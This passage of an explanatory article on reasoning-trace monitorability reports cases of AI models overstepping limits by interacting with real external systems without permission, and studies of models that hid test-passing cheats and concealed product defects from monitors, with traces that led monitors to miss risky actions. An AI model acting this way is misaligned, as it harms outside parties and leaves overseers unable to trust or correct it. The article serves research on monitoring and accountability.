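The researchers also edited the transcript and let the model continue. When they added signs at one point that the outside system was real, the share of traces in which the model acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead in about 45% of runs, as before. This is the best evidence against July's explanation, because if the model had acted only because it believed the system was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often. It abandoned its original route in every run only when the text stated unambiguously that the system was on the public internet.

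The model's own recent activity also influenced what it did. A reminder of the task's limits stopped 90% of runs when it came right before the next step, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier. A model is unlikely to write in its trace that it is continuing because it has already started.

The activations added little, and Anthropic treats the findings from them as weak evidence. Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of them the natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the environment was real. Some descriptions of later answers also mentioned "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic notes that this may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

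### A trace can also be right about what mattered

Edited runs supported the trace from Claude Opus 4.7, in which the model had written that its target was real but belonged to the exercise. A record confirming that the target was a real business made almost no difference, and the model still interacted with it in about two-thirds of runs. A notice that access was not permitted reduced that share to 23%. The decision therefore depended on permission, as one would expect from the trace.

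Opus 4.7 had little basis for believing it had permission. When Anthropic asked whether it did, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when the researchers then asked who had given it permission, it always answered that it had none.

In an unreleased research model, a statement in the trace could determine what the model did next. When researchers reran the model from a point where it had recognised a real company, it backed away in only 5.5% of reruns. It backed away every time when they started its trace with a statement that the situation was real, and never when the statement said the internet was simulated. This fits the experiment in which planted lines made models leave Einstein off a list.

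One automated monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the trace, but only about 1% when it could, because the trace led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. With the research model, however, the monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the actions, and it would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm in its trace. A reviewer should therefore assess an agent's actions without the trace first, and then read the trace.

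Anthropic investigated its own models, and language models did much of the grading. The company considers comparisons between conditions more reliable than individual percentages. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR access to further transcripts and to staff for an independent investigation.

### Training models to write more informative traces

A more informative trace would make such investigations easier. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proposed a reward for traces that contain information about the output beyond what the prompt provides. The model writes several traces and outputs for the same prompt. For each output, the reward is

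log P(output, given its own trace) − log(average of P(output, given each trace in the group))

divided by the length of the output. Suppose the fund's agent writes four traces, and its decision to sell has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward before dividing is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.3), or about 1.1. If the decision has a probability of 0.9 after all four traces, the reward is zero. Training therefore favours traces on which the output depends.

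The reward does not check whether the trace gives the real reason. "The loss is close to the limit, so I will sell" predicts the sale very well and could earn a high reward, although it leaves out the article. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that an after-the-fact explanation, or a trace that repeats part of the answer, can also carry information about the output.

They tested the reward on three tasks, each with a loophole. In the coding task, for example, a model could pass by hard-coding the answers to the tests it could see. On two of the tasks, a monitor became worse at detecting such cheating from the trace even when training rewarded only passing the task. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made the monitor less accurate on all three. The proposed reward kept the monitor's accuracy high on coding and mathematics, but its effect on the third task was less clear. A language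 model also rated, from 0 to 4, how completely the traces explained the output.

| Training reward | Coding | Mathematics | Translating theorems into a formal language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Passing the task and satisfying the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Both, plus informative traces | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The mathematics column shows that such ratings can be unreliable. Rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor raised the completeness score by more than a point but made the traces more misleading. A judge can give a high score to a detailed derivation that has nothing to do with how the model chose its output.

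*Monitorability Is Trainable* uses the same idea in a separate stage of training, without any reward for right answers. This stage concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalises changes in which outputs follow from a given trace, which discourages the model from developing a private code.

One test began with a coding model that had learned to hide its cheating. A monitor reading the traces detected 1.4% of the cheating solutions before the new training and 37.4% afterwards. The average trace grew from 53 to 237 tokens, but length explains little of the improvement, because detection reached only 3.9% for a model trained just to write longer traces. Another test began with a customer-service model that had learned to conceal product defects. A monitor detected 39.5% of its deceptive replies before the new training and 93.1% afterwards.

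Much of the change came from the model behaving differently. The coding model's cheating fell from 86% to 27% of solutions, mainly because it wrote traces that led to correct code. Retraining improved the model, but it doesn't explain the earlier model's decisions. If the fund retrained its agent this way after the sale, the new agent's traces would be poor evidence of why the old one sold.

The researchers also counted traces with at least one consequential step, the measure that Du and colleagues introduced. The share rose from 24% to 32% on ethical questions with a misleading hint, and from 42% to between 43% and 46% on hard science questions, but the margins of error overlap widely. The traces on the ethical questions also became about twice as long, so consequential steps made up a smaller part of them.

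*Monitorability Is Trainable* acknowledges that its evidence on faithfulness is tentative. In the coding and customer-service tests, outputs depended more on the traces and matched them better, but dependence did not increase on three sets of harmful requests. A trace that matches the output may still misrepresent how the model reached it. The paper also leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

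### Accountability and its cost

In *Suspicious Minds*, a Lawfare article that opens with this summer's incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that scrutability must not be sacrificed for greater capability. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) had already argued for agents that obey the law in *Law-Following AI*, where they warned that agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them.

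Criminal liability generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable mental state, according to an article in Just Security. A trader who misread an instruction and one who deliberately ignored it could place the same order.

Responsibility may depend on what caused an agent's action, whether or not the agent has a mental state. If software dropped the fund manager's instruction, the software's maker may be responsible. If the loss rule was badly written, the fund may be. If someone planted the article to make agents sell, responsibility may lie outside both firms. The event log could look the same in all three cases. LawAI, an institute for law and AI, wants mandatory incident reporting to come with the ability to investigate serious incidents, because it considers companies' voluntary reports insufficient.

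Developers can object that readable reasoning is too expensive. OpenAI found that longer traces are easier to monitor, but every extra token takes time and money. Better pretraining also seems to help models do more without writing out their reasoning, and a company that avoided such improvements could end up with a weaker product than a competitor that didn't. For some decisions, readable reasoning would also have little benefit. A conventional program that blocked the sale of any shares the manager wanted to hold would have prevented the loss, whatever the agent's reasons.

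This is a good argument against requiring readable reasoning everywhere, but a much weaker one against keeping evidence. Storing inputs and old versions of a model doesn't make a new model less capable. It would also let investigators examine decisions that have no simple check, for example by testing whether an applicant's religion affected a loan decision.

It is still unclear how much capability a model loses when it writes more informative traces. In one test in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the researchers trained a model to write shorter traces, which made them less informative. Extra training then recovered 56% of the lost informativeness on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports two changes to training that improved both monitorability and performance.

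Anwar and colleagues found a less encouraging result. A model trained to produce informative traces answered 81.6% of science questions correctly, compared with 91.4% for one trained to answer correctly. But with a prompt that described how the trace reward worked, the two scored almost the same, 90.0% and 89.8%. None of these experiments measures what a developer would lose by giving up a stronger base model or a design such as looped layers.
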